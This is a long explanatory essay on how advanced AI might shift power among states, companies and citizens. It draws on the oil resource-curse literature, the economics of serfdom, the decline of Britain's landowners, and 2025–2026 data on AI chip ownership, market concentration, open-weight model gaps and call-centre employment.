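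| What officials can see | Cameras and data streams, which AI analyses as they come in | Little, because people use AI to hide money and identities, and AI agents generate too much activity to follow |
| How the law works | Machines catch every small offence | Agencies cannot keep up |
| How offices are organised | A few people direct one central system | Slow offices lose out to organisations built around AI |

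The third row describes how people could lose freedom without any new law. In 2022, the American road safety regulator made Tesla recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. The software had learned this from human drivers, who often do it and rarely get a ticket. Many laws are tolerable only because officials overlook small breaches. Those laws would become harsh if a machine reported every breach.

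A state could become despotic toward some people and absent for others at the same time. Bullock and colleagues describe how America's tax agency uses fairly crude software to audit people who claim a tax credit for low-paid workers. The agency targets them because their returns are simple enough for the software to handle, while rich people's finances are too complicated. AI accountants could widen this gap in scrutiny, although Bullock and colleagues hope that better AI at the agency would narrow it. A government might come to see everything Ana does and almost nothing her landlord does, leaving her under the despotic Leviathan and her landlord under the absent one.

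Bullock and colleagues propose safeguards including privacy technology, human officials who supervise the AI, and regulators that adapt faster. Hammond, in the earlier essays, urges governments to adopt AI themselves so that they don't fall behind. But nearly everything that would help a tax office or police force keep up with AI-equipped criminals would also help it watch everybody else, so a country moving away from one edge of the corridor has to check how close it is to the other.

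### Bremmer's three futures, and the one that arrived

The political analyst Ian Bremmer focuses on a smaller group of challengers, the largest technology companies. His consultancy, Eurasia Group, calls a world in which they rival states "technopolar". According to its *Technopolarity* (2023), these companies have two advantages: they set the rules in digital space, where people spend more and more of their lives, and they supply much of the infrastructure that governments run on.

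In 2021, Bremmer sorted tech companies by their aims in *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* Globalists want governments to leave them alone so they can sell everywhere. Nationalists serve their home state. Techno-utopians have charismatic founders who hope to replace governments. Bremmer also described three possible futures, and later explained what would lead to each in a talk, *Who runs the world?* In May 2025, he returned to these futures in a Foreign Affairs essay (reprinted in TEW List's *The Clash of Governments and Big Tech*) and concluded that the outcome was "not quite any of the scenarios".

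| Future | What would lead to it | What Bremmer saw by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology cold war | Governments assert themselves and companies fall in line | True of China, but in America companies were shaping policy |
| Globalised digital order | Companies stay independent and keep selling worldwide | Trade barriers and security rules were breaking up the global market |
| Technopolar order | Digital space becomes the main arena of power and governments fade | Companies had grown stronger, but by joining forces with the state |

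Bremmer now describes a hybrid of corporate and state power. Social media companies grew with little government help, but AI, rockets and advanced chips need public money, permits or protection. Rivalry with China also made influence in Washington more valuable. So some founders who had once hoped to make the state obsolete tried to capture it instead. Elon Musk spent nearly $300 million on the 2024 elections and then received sweeping authority over federal staff and data while still running his companies. In China, by contrast, companies take orders from the Communist Party. Bremmer thinks the two systems are becoming alike in practice, since both concentrate power in people the public can't hold to account.

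Bremmer conceded that the American alliance might not last, and Musk was already planning to step back, but the damage might outlast the alliance. He expected the cuts to the civil service to leave gaps that only private technology firms could fill. This is the same transfer of public functions that Hammond describes, but brought about more deliberately.

This hybrid is a poor fit for the cyberpunk scenario because the state keeps its army and police, although different people influence those who command them. It looks much more like concentrated control, with companies and officials sharing power and sometimes fighting over it, as Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) describes. It also counts against the predictions of techno-utopian founders, since the ones who wanted power in the 2020s went to Washington to get it.

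### Data centres that a state can find

Those founders had good reason to go to Washington. Bremmer pointed out in 2021 that cyberspace runs on servers, money and people, all in territory that some state controls. Advanced AI strengthens this objection to the weak-state theory. It needs enormous numbers of specialised chips, housed in buildings that use as much electricity as a city, and nobody can hide such a building from the government that connects it to the grid. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing clusters, measured by performance, and China about 15%. Those two governments could therefore send inspectors or soldiers to about 90% of the total. Even Hammond's scenario includes a worldwide rush to nationalise computing power by 2027, which seems to show states gaining control.

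Bradford (2026), in *How Technology Is Reshaping the World Order*, explains that governments hesitate to restrain technology companies, even when they have the power to, because they need them for economic growth and national security. Segal adds that the leading laboratories understand their systems better than regulators do, so a government that seized a data centre might struggle to make good use of it. But the companies also need the state's permits, contracts and protection. The state's dependence on them gives them a strong bargaining position, which is much less power than a private army would give them.

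The objection fails for most other countries. Together they have only the remaining 10% or so of the computing power, and a government in Nairobi or Lima can't send police to a data centre in Virginia. Segal warns that AI companies could cut off weaker states in a dispute over taxes or content rules. A state in that position has lost power to a foreign company and the government behind it, though it may still keep order at home.

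### Copies that nobody can recall

Defenders of the weak-state theory answer that the data centres matter less than they seem to, because training a leading model takes a vast one but running a copy of an open-weight model takes far less computing power. A government that controls every large data centre in the country therefore controls the newest AI, but not the older open-weight models that people can run elsewhere. In Hammond's scenario, powerful computers eventually become so common that the whole system of AI safety rules breaks down, even though he expects the best closed models to pull further ahead of the open ones.

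The New Atlantis' *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State* argues that cheap AI-guided drones will let small groups in fragile places, such as parts of Yemen and Pakistan, attack distant infrastructure and so undermine political authority. The groups would not have to defeat an army if they could make a district too expensive to govern.

How much open models weaken the state in a rich country depends on what the police have. A gang might have a two-year-old model and ten drones, while the state could run a million copies of a newer model, watch every road and guard the power stations. The state has the advantage if it uses these capabilities, but if its police are still waiting for approval to buy the software, the gang may operate successfully for years. In rich countries, the argument from open models therefore depends on Hammond's claim about slow adoption. The argument is most convincing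 for places where the state was already losing its monopoly of force before AI.

Widespread access could also strengthen the state. After the attacks of September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, the United States introduced airport checks and surveillance powers that it has since kept and expanded. Hammond supports open models as a check on monopoly, but he warns their keenest advocates that releasing dangerous capabilities faster than defences can develop might bring about the surveillance state they fear. A frightened public will pay for protection, probably from the government if the country has competent police. On Ana's street in the cyberpunk story, the protection came from a security company because the police came only when someone paid.

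## Historical comparisons

Forecasters cite the printing press among other precedents, but oil matters more to the argument because Drago and Laine's intelligence curse is based on the idea that income from AI will affect governments much as income from oil has. Political scientists have been measuring oil's effect for 25 years and still disagree about its size and where it occurs.

### Does oil keep rulers in power?

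The best-known test is *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), by the political scientist Michael Ross. Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, scoring each from 0 to 10 for democracy. He found that higher fuel exports, as a share of the economy, predicted a lower score five years later, after allowing for factors such as a country's income, its religion and how democratic it already was. A country as reliant on oil exports as Kuwait or Nigeria was in 1995 would lose about 1.5 points for that reason alone.

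Oil damaged democracy most in poor countries. Ross's model predicts that a country of 20 million people with an average income of $800 would lose 0.93 points on the democracy scale within five years of finding a field worth $10 billion a year. With an average income of $8,000, it would lose only 0.16 points. Oil had no visible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States. Exports of food and other crops did no harm either, which fits the theory, since farming employs many people and brings the state little money directly.

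Ross tested several explanations. A government with oil money can tax people lightly and spend generously on them, so they may demand less say in government. It can also pay for more repression. Ross found some support for both explanations, but allowing for taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17%, and allowing for military spending reduced it by only 6%. The effect of taxes also faded within two or three years, so Ross concluded that people respond to a tax rise quickly or not at all.

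Comparing countries with one another has a well-known weakness. Saudi Arabia may be undemocratic for reasons older than its oil. Researchers can get around this by comparing each country only with its own past, and when Ross did so, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. (He reports this in a footnote.)

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, made the same kind of comparison with records going back to 1800. In their main model, which covers 163 countries, higher oil income goes with slightly more democracy. They also examined 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, one at a time. Only eight tended to become less democratic as resource income rose, while 19 tended to become more democratic and 26 showed no clear pattern.

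Andersen and Ross (2014) then reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change*. They point out that countries produced hardly any oil for most of those two centuries. In 1949, only four countries produced at least $100 worth per person. Foreign companies also took most of the profit until the 1970s, when governments seized the industry. By one estimate, the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% in 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without oil became democracies more than twice as often as those with it.

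Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but the rest of the world democratized much faster. Haber and Menaldo missed this gap partly because they compared oil states with their own past and not with other countries.

Andersen and Ross make the stronger case in this exchange, though the effect they find is small. They estimate that oil explains about 3% of the variation in democracy scores within the oil-producing countries after 1984. They think their model understates the effect, because other studies find that oil helps dictatorships survive but has no effect, on average, on democracies. The United States leads in AI and is already a democracy, so the oil record gives little reason to expect AI income alone to end democracy there. There is more reason to worry about China, where AI income could help the one-party government last longer.

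Oil began to protect rulers when governments collected the money from it. AI companies currently collect most of the income from AI, so the closer comparison may be the oil industry before 1970, when a few private firms kept the profits and host governments got much less. In that case, the firms would deserve the most scrutiny. A government that nationalised its AI companies, or relied on taxing them for revenue, would move closer to the position of the oil states after 1980.

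More recent evidence comes from countries whose oil is running out. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) followed 36 producers past their peak. Ten years later, 33 were more democratic. Because many countries became more democratic in those decades anyway, the change relative to the other producers in the sample is more informative. It averaged 9 percentage points after 15 years. Government revenue fell, protests increased and elections became more competitive. These findings are less encouraging for AI, because data centres do not run out as oil fields do. Competition could reduce the income from AI by driving down prices, but this is not guaranteed.

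Other scholars doubt that the curse is general. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that it is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Indonesia and Mexico became democracies while producing a lot of oil, and oil may have paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. They also think the small Gulf emirates distort the statistics through survivorship bias, because researchers count the rulers who kept a state and overlook those whose territory a neighbour absorbed. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, report that scholars still disagree about whether the curse exists, though they see substantial evidence that large oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule.

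### Norway, Alaska and the Gulf

People who expect AI wealth to be widely shared often cite Norway and Alaska, while pessimists cite the Gulf states. These places had very different institutions when the oil money arrived.

| | Institutions before oil | When oil arrived | What residents receive | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | A constitution from 1814, parliamentary government from 1884, votes for women from 1913 | First major field found in 1969 | Public services, partly paid for by a state investment fund | An elected parliament |
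| Alaska | An elected legislature and courts, as an American state from 1959 | Largest field found in 1968 | A yearly cash dividend since 1982 | The elected legislature and governor |
| Kuwait | A ruling family under British protection, which relied on merchants for money | Exports from 1946 | Public jobs and services, with no income tax | The ruling family, sometimes checked by an elected assembly |

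Ross cites research showing that oil made Kuwait's rulers less accountable to the merchants they had once needed. Kuwaitis later gained an elected assembly with some real power, but in 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution. According to Smith and Waldner, the Arabian Peninsula before oil was unusual in having tribal societies, no peasantry or class of large landlords, and hardly any state structures until the mid-twentieth century. Few organised groups could bargain with a ruler who suddenly became rich.

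Alaska shows how a public dividend works when voters have power. In 1976, voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of oil royalties into a fund whose principal the legislature cannot spend. The dividend comes from the fund's earnings, which lack that protection. When oil prices were low in 2016, the governor vetoed about half of that year's payment, and the state's supreme court ruled that residents had no automatic right to the rest. In 2018, Alaskans elected a new governor who had promised to restore full payments. Residents could lose a dividend suddenly, as Trammell and Ho's ranking of schemes would predict, but they could also use elections to punish the officials responsible.

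Norway is a weaker test than it looks because it never relied on oil nearly as heavily as the Gulf did. In Ross's figures for 1995, its fuel exports were 13% of GDP, compared with 46% for Kuwait. Botswana is arguably a better example for optimists. Its mineral exports were 35% of GDP, the highest mineral share on Ross's list, and it has held competitive elections since independence in 1966. Van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, names it alongside Norway as an economic success and asks why others did so much worse. Guyana, which found oil in 2015, is a current test. Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, find that oil has not fundamentally transformed its politics, though it has had little time to do so.

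These cases suggest that established democracies can receive a windfall and stay democratic. But all of these countries still needed their people while the money came in. Norwegians staff the hospitals, pay income tax and serve in the army. The Gulf states need workers too, although they bring most of them in from abroad and can send them home. Oil-rich rulers also depend on soldiers, who can bargain over their loyalty. Andersen and colleagues describe how these rulers spend heavily to buy it. A government with automated police would have both an oil state's income and less need for loyal soldiers, a combination that no country in these studies has had.

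### Why lords needed serfs

The economics of serfdom does not support the popular use of "feudal" to describe a future in which a few owners control AI and everyone else depends on them. In *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970), the economist Evsey Domar revived an older idea that landowners force people to work when workers are scarce and land is plentiful.

Domar argued that free land, free peasants and a class of landowners who do no work cannot all exist together. Suppose a peasant family can grow ten sacks of grain a year on land that anyone may take, and needs six to survive. A lord who wants to hire the family must offer about ten, because they could grow that much for themselves, and this leaves him nothing. If the law ties them to his estate, he can take up to four sacks. Now suppose the population grows until all the good land has an owner. Families with nowhere else to go will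 work for little more than six sacks, and the lord can live off the rest without tying them to his estate.

Domar took the idea from Russian history. Domar (1989) recounts in *Capitalism, Socialism, and Serfdom* that sixteenth-century peasants left central Russia for newly conquered land in the east and southeast. The men who held estates in return for military service were short of workers and lost many to richer landlords. Under their pressure, the government gradually restricted peasants' freedom to move.

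Serfdom declined in western Europe after the Black Death in the fourteenth century, even though workers had become scarce, as Naked Capitalism's *Labour Scarcity and Labour Coercion* (2018) notes. Scarcity gives lords a reason to use force, but it also gives peasants more bargaining power, so the result depends partly on whose side the government takes. Klein and Ogilvie's *Was Domar Right?* tries to isolate the economic effect of scarcity using data from 1757 on 11,349 Bohemian villages, all already under serfdom. Lords there demanded more forced labour where workers were scarcer. This supports Domar's claim that scarcity encourages coercion, but it does not explain why Bohemia had serfdom in the first place.

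Full automation would create the opposite of Domar's conditions. *Three types of literature regarding the world of AI* (Milanovic, 2026) describes economists' worry that AI will create a "surplus population" of displaced workers who cannot find new jobs. Nobody passes laws to stop surplus workers from leaving. A medieval lord had to keep his serfs alive and reasonably safe because his income depended on them. If Ana lives on payments from an AI company, she may be more dependent than a serf, but the company has no economic reason to hold on to her.

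The Highland Clearances might be a better precedent for her position. In the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, landlords in Scotland who could earn more from sheep than from tenants evicted thousands of families. Many of those families found work in Glasgow or farmed in Canada. If AI did nearly all work everywhere, moving would not help the people it displaced.

### Technofeudalism

Some writers think a new feudalism has already arrived, before any general replacement of human labour. The economist Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister, argued in 2021 that technofeudalism was taking over. In his account, digital platforms have replaced markets, and rent has replaced profit as the main source of power. Amazon, for example, is not really a market, because one company owns it, decides which customers see which goods, and takes a cut of every merchant's sales. People who post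 on social media improve the platform owner's property without pay.

In *The Neofeudalising Tendency of Communicative Capitalism*, the political theorist Jodi Dean makes a similar case in more detail, describing Amazon as a kind of toll road. Merchants pay a fee to sell there, and also feel compelled to buy its advertising and use its warehouses because Amazon ranks their products lower in search results if they don't. Amazon also demotes merchants who charge less on another site. Dean adds that three companies control about 65% of cloud computing, on which AI developers depend.

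Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology, was at first drawn to the technofeudal idea but later rejected it. He argues that big technology companies are still capitalist because they invest enormous sums in equipment and research, sell products such as advertising and computing power, and fear being overtaken. Capitalists have always used monopoly, rent and help from the state when they could get them, so finding all three at Amazon does not prove that a new system has begun.

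Morozov seems right about the economics, since a medieval lord did not have to rebuild his estate every few years to keep up with a rival. But a merchant whom Amazon removes is harmed whether or not Amazon is capitalist, and Dean has strong evidence that a platform can ruin a business that relies on it. That evidence does not quite show one-sided dependence, because Amazon could easily lose any one merchant but could not lose all of them. Dean also expects people who lose their jobs to end up as drivers, cleaners and nannies for the rich. That future does look somewhat feudal, but it would last only as long as people cost less than robots.

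In spiked's *AI is ushering in a techno-feudal future* (October 2026), the columnist Joel Kotkin calls the leading technology companies more powerful than any state except China. He likens their owners to the barons who forced King John to accept Magna Carta at Runnymede in 1215. Kotkin writes that several of these companies are each "worth more" than Italy or Canada. This appears to compare the companies' market value with the countries' annual output, and Italy can also tax, conscript and imprison people, which the companies cannot. Unlike the companies' owners, the barons had castles and knights, and they had taken London before the king gave in.

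Kotkin also mentions that technology executives go along with their staff's politics because they "fear their employees", in the words of a former business lobbyist. If so, the new barons still depend on skilled workers who could leave. AI that replaced those workers would free the owners from that dependence and make Kotkin's comparison more accurate.

In *The End Of Upward Mobility*, a September essay in the magazine Noema, the economist Branko Milanović and the historian Nils Gilman (2026) find that the present elite is unusual in a way the feudal comparison misses, because many of its members have high incomes from both work and capital. They begin with James Burnham's 1941 prediction that managers would push the owners of capital aside. Managers did gain power, but by becoming owners themselves. About 3% of Americans are now in the top tenth for both income from work and income from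 capital, a share that has grown since the early 1980s. In Mexico, it is less than 1%, because the rich there mostly don't work for a salary and well-paid doctors own comparatively little.

This overlap has allowed ambitious people, such as surgeons and executives, to join the owners of capital by earning a high salary and saving a lot of it. Internazionale, which published the essay in Italian as *La classe dominante ai tempi dell’intelligenza artificiale* (2026), summarises its conclusion as the end of a forty-year balance in which the same people held the best jobs and much of the capital income. If AI takes over the best-paid work, people will lose this route to ownership, as L Rudolf L also argued. Milanović and Gilman add evidence that the route was important in the United States, though it was always narrow.

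### What happened to Britain's landowners

In Burnham's time, the rising class joined the owners. Millidge instead expects AIs to displace human owners, and compares the human owners to a landed aristocracy during industrialisation. Britain is the obvious place to test this comparison, because it industrialised first and its landowners began with most of the wealth and nearly all the political power.

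British landowners' economic importance shrank much as Millidge describes. Farming fell from about a third of Britain's national income in 1801 to about 6% in 1901, without anyone confiscating the land. But their political power lasted far longer. In the 1870s, about a century after the first large cotton mills, roughly 7,000 people still owned four fifths of the land in the United Kingdom. A marquess, Lord Salisbury, was prime minister until 1902, and the House of Lords could block any law until 1911.

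Competition from new industry, cheap imported grain and inheritance taxes all eventually weakened Britain's landowners. Railways and steamships brought cheap American grain to Europe, and the price of wheat in Britain fell by more than half between the 1870s and 1894, which lowered farm rents. Parliament gave most working men the vote in 1867 and 1884. Governments that answered to those voters taxed inherited estates from 1894, at rates that reached 40% for the largest ones by 1919.

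Only the first of these causes resembles Millidge's argument. The others depended on the country needing its workers in factories and, during the First World War, in the trenches. If AI removed that need, human owners might face less pressure from the rest of the population than British landowners did. They could then keep power from other people for longer, whether or not they lost it to the machines.

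Losing power did not make the landowners poor. Families with coal under their fields or streets built on them often did very well. The Grosvenor family, which owns much of Mayfair and Belgravia in London, is still among the richest in the country. Such families stayed rich by owning some of what became valuable next, but they kept their income for longer than their influence. Millidge expects the same of human owners.

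Britain's new rich also wanted to join the old landed elite. Factory owners bought country houses, accepted titles and married their children into landed families, which gave both groups good reasons to protect each other's property. An AI system would have no use for titles or marriage ties. The history of the British aristocracy therefore can't show whether such a system would respect the property of people it had overtaken, which depends on how its developers build it.

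The change could also be much faster. An economy that grows by 2% a year, roughly Britain's rate in the nineteenth century, becomes about seven times larger in a century. At 15% a year, the rate in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, it would take 14 years. Elections, court cases and inheritances might not speed up to match. Owners of old capital might therefore keep their legal powers well after they lost their economic importance, as the House of Lords did, or they might lose control before anyone thought to change the law.

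## Market data on AI supply, prices and jobs

Market shares and payrolls from 2025 and 2026 help in judging how dependent customers are on AI suppliers, because they show how many suppliers a customer can choose from and how hard it is to leave one. They also give early evidence of who gains when machines do more of the work. They cannot show who will command the police in 2040, because political power need not follow economic importance, as Britain's landowners showed.

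### Who owns the computers

The table shows roughly who owned the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI, and its data. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do as many operations per second.

| Owner | Millions of H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
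|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 | 25% |
| Microsoft | Just under 3.5 | 17% |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12% |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11% |
| Oracle | Just over 1 | 5% |
| All Chinese companies | About 1 | Just over 5% |

Epoch AI calculates that the five American companies together owned 71% of the total, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Its figure for the Chinese share is lower than the 15% that Segal gives, but the two figures measure different things. Segal compares countries by the performance of their chip clusters, while Epoch AI counts chips by owner and leaves out smuggled chips and any that Chinese firms rent abroad. American ownership does not always mean control by the US government, because American companies build many data centres in other countries, whose governments could send in their own inspectors.

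The companies behind the best-known models own very little of this hardware. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and from Google, which sells a rival model. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These estimates are very uncertain, and DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

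These estimates add up to about 6.1 million, or roughly 30% of the world's stock. Much of the rest runs advertising, recommendations and other companies' software. A company that rents out chips, such as Google, could put pressure on a developer by refusing to renew its lease, which would also hurt the developer's customers. But there is also a lot of hardware that a new developer could try to rent, and its owners want to rent it out because chips go out of date even when idle.

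The owners keep adding to their stock. In 2025, capital spending was around $130 billion at Amazon, $91 billion at Google's parent company, Alphabet, and $72 billion at Meta. Microsoft spent $88 billion in its financial year to June 2025. These totals include warehouses and offices as well as data centres. By comparison, Segal puts US government spending on non-defence AI research at about $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025.

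Heavy spending early in a boom does not guarantee lasting power. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, describes the American telecommunications boom, when listed carriers raised their yearly capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then cut it to $49 billion by 2002. WorldCom and Global Crossing failed, and later internet companies grew partly by using the fibre that the carriers had laid. A forecast of corporate political influence in 2020 based on the carriers' 1999 market shares would have missed Facebook, which did not exist yet.

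Marciniak also points out that today's big investors are mostly very profitable firms, unlike the indebted carriers, and that AI chips lose their value much faster than fibre. They are therefore more likely than WorldCom was to survive a crash, and newcomers would get less of value from any that failed.

### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Economists often describe how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares:

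HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and four equal firms score 4 × 25², or 2,500. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the index rises when the largest firm gains market share from smaller ones, even if no firm leaves the market. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score. The American antitrust agencies' 2023 guidelines classify a market that scores above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

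Menlo Ventures' *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) estimates how businesses divide their spending on model APIs, which let a company's software send requests to a model.

| | Share in 2025 | Squared | Share in 2026 | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 1,600 | 55% | 3,025 |
| OpenAI | 27% | 729 | 31% | 961 |
| Google | 21% | 441 | 9% | 81 |
| All others | 12% | 0 to 144 | 5% | 0 to 25 |
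| **Index** | | **2,770 to 2,914** | | **4,067 to 4,092** |

The index is a range because Menlo Ventures' headline figures do not break down the rest of the market, which could belong to one firm or to hundreds. Either way, in one year the market went from the equivalent of about three and a half equal-sized firms to about two and a half. Ownership of AI chips is much less concentrated, with an index of roughly 1,200 to 1,400.

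Menlo Ventures invests in Anthropic, and other surveys put OpenAI first. An earlier survey by a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in OpenAI, found that OpenAI received about 56% of large companies' spending on models. In *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026), 33% of the 162 companies that named a main platform for running AI agents named OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic. The spending surveys still agree that the market is concentrated, since a 56% share alone adds 3,136 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index.

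Customers in a concentrated market aren't necessarily dependent on their suppliers. If a customer can switch overnight between two suppliers, neither poses much danger to it. Suppliers can also depend on their customers. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) analyses payments by American businesses that use the finance company Ramp and finds that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. Firms in the top 1% typically spend $10,200 per employee per month on AI, while the median firm spends $16.32. OpenAI would try hard to keep one of those large customers, but losing Ana's former employer would barely affect its revenue.

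### How easily customers leave

Many firms buy AI from more than one supplier. In October 2026, 56.8% of the businesses in Ramp's data paid for AI, 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. The last two figures add up to 28.6 points more than the first, so at least 28.6% of businesses, or half of those that paid for AI, must have paid both companies. If one company closed their accounts, these businesses would still have the other.

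The leading supplier to businesses has also changed. OpenAI's share of business use fell from half at the end of 2023 to 25% by the middle of 2025, when Anthropic had 32%, according to Menlo Ventures (2025). Yet only 11% of teams had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from their existing supplier, according to BigDATAwire's *Menlo Ventures Report* (2025), which covers the same survey.

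Rapid growth helps reconcile these findings. Menlo Ventures estimates that business spending on AI rose from $33 billion to $177 billion in a year. Most of the money in the market is therefore new, and a company can take the lead by winning new projects without getting customers to move existing ones. Google's share of API spending fell from 21% to 9%, but if API spending grew as fast as AI spending overall, Google's API sales still more than doubled. Once growth slows, the 11% who switch will matter more, and a leader could be much harder to displace.

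### Open-weight models as a way out

A customer refused by every supplier could fall back on an open-weight model. To estimate how much this customer would lose, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the release of each open model's weights and the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as well on a common index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind at its release on November 4. On December 3 it was still the best open model, and the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in 2025, so the gap has not clearly widened or narrowed.

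Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI's own capabilities index shows an average gap of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Open models may therefore look better on public tests than they are in use. These comparisons all exclude models that the leading companies have built but not released.

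The most relevant figure for the cyberpunk scenario is probably the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, puts it at six to seven months. A company or police force with the newest closed model has about that long to find and repair weaknesses before anyone with enough hardware can look for them with an equally good open model. A large software company can do a lot in six months, but a small town's water utility might not be able to.

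Customers who want an open model currently depend on a few developers for new releases. Yue (2026), in *Global corporate AI spending reaches $176.8 billion*, gives Menlo Ventures' breakdown of American businesses' spending on open models: 61% goes to Moonshot's Kimi, 15% to DeepSeek, 11% to Zhipu's GLM and 7% to Llama. The concentration index for this part of the market is about 4,100, nearly identical to that for API spending as a whole. Moonshot could stop publishing new models, either by choice or because its government required it.

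The best open models are also too large for a computer in Ana's basement. Amazon Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 14 H100s. Most people would therefore have to rent the hardware, quite possibly from one of the five companies that own most of it. There are many more companies renting out hardware than making leading models, so people would have more choice, but they would still not be independent.

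### What a new developer would need

Training a leading model takes less computing than many outsiders assumed. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discloses that Anthropic used under 10^26 arithmetic operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, says the figure covers every stage of training. A commenter replied that the strongest Claude models may have used more, since Kaplan's disclosure covers only "most" of the models.

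An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second at the precision usual in training, and a developer might get 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 30,000 H100s could do 10^26 operations in 96 days. Those chips would make up about 0.15% of the world's AI computing power, and renting them for the 96 days at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $140 million. Many large companies and most rich countries' governments could afford that.

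Newcomers with enough chips for the final training run would still be a long way from a leading model, because that run is a small part of the cost. OpenAI has committed to spending around $50 billion on computing in 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. These experiments produce the methods that make an efficient final run possible. Anthropic does not publish most of its methods, and a newcomer with the same chips and ordinary methods would get a weaker model. Kaplan's figure therefore suggests that hardware is a smaller barrier than it seemed and knowledge is a larger one. That knowledge may be harder to keep than a data centre, since departing employees take some of it with them.

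The figure also weakens the argument that governments can easily find anyone who trains advanced AI. Including cooling and other overheads, 30,000 H100s draw about 42 megawatts, which is closer to the demand of a large factory than of a city. backslashN worries that international agreements based on monitoring large clusters would not work if smaller, unmonitored clusters are enough to train advanced AI.

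SpaceXAI, the most successful recent entrant so far, was already large, with more than 600,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Its share of paying businesses in Ramp's data rose by 2.2 percentage points in October 2026, to 6.3%. Kharazian expects it to turn the contest between Anthropic and OpenAI into a three-way race. A third large competitor would give customers more choice and probably lower prices, but it would not show that a company without such resources can enter the market.

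### Falling prices

The price of a fixed level of AI ability has fallen very fast. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, a model as good as GPT-3.5 on a standard test of knowledge cost $20 per million tokens (roughly, pieces of words) in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024, a fall of about nineteenfold a year. Kharazian finds that the average price businesses paid per token fell by 21% in October 2026, though an average can also fall because customers switch to cheaper models.

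Businesses still pay much more for the best models. Yue reports average prices of $0.70 per million tokens for closed models and $0.13 for open ones, so buyers pay over five times as much per token for models that are some months ahead. Open models' share of use rose from 11% to 19% in a year, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. Suppliers have tried to take advantage of this demand for the best models. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* describes how Anthropic took a hard line on discounts, which gave OpenAI an opening to offer customers more flexible terms.

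Whether last year's AI is good enough depends on the task. If Ana wants to translate a letter or check a lease, an old model will do, and it will soon cost her almost nothing. If she sues her landlord, she may need a model as good as his. A company competing with another or defending itself against hackers may also need a model as good as its opponent's. Falling prices are good evidence for abundance in tasks where an old model is enough. In contests, people may have to keep paying whoever has the newest model, however cheap the old ones become.

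### Call centres and junior programmers

Call centres are one of the clearest cases of a decline in jobs exposed to AI. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts worldwide employment 5.3% below its peak of December 2023. Employment had grown year over year in every quarter since 2009, but it fell in each of the last eight. In middle-income countries, call centre employment moved in line with other office work until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. It then stalled or shrank while other office work kept growing. A general slump is therefore an unlikely explanation, though something else specific to call centres could have changed at the same time.

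Few of the workers who left moved to better-paid jobs. In middle-income countries, 10.8% of those who changed jobs went into technical or customer roles where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay. The call centre operator TP aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through a programme of AI and cost cuts.

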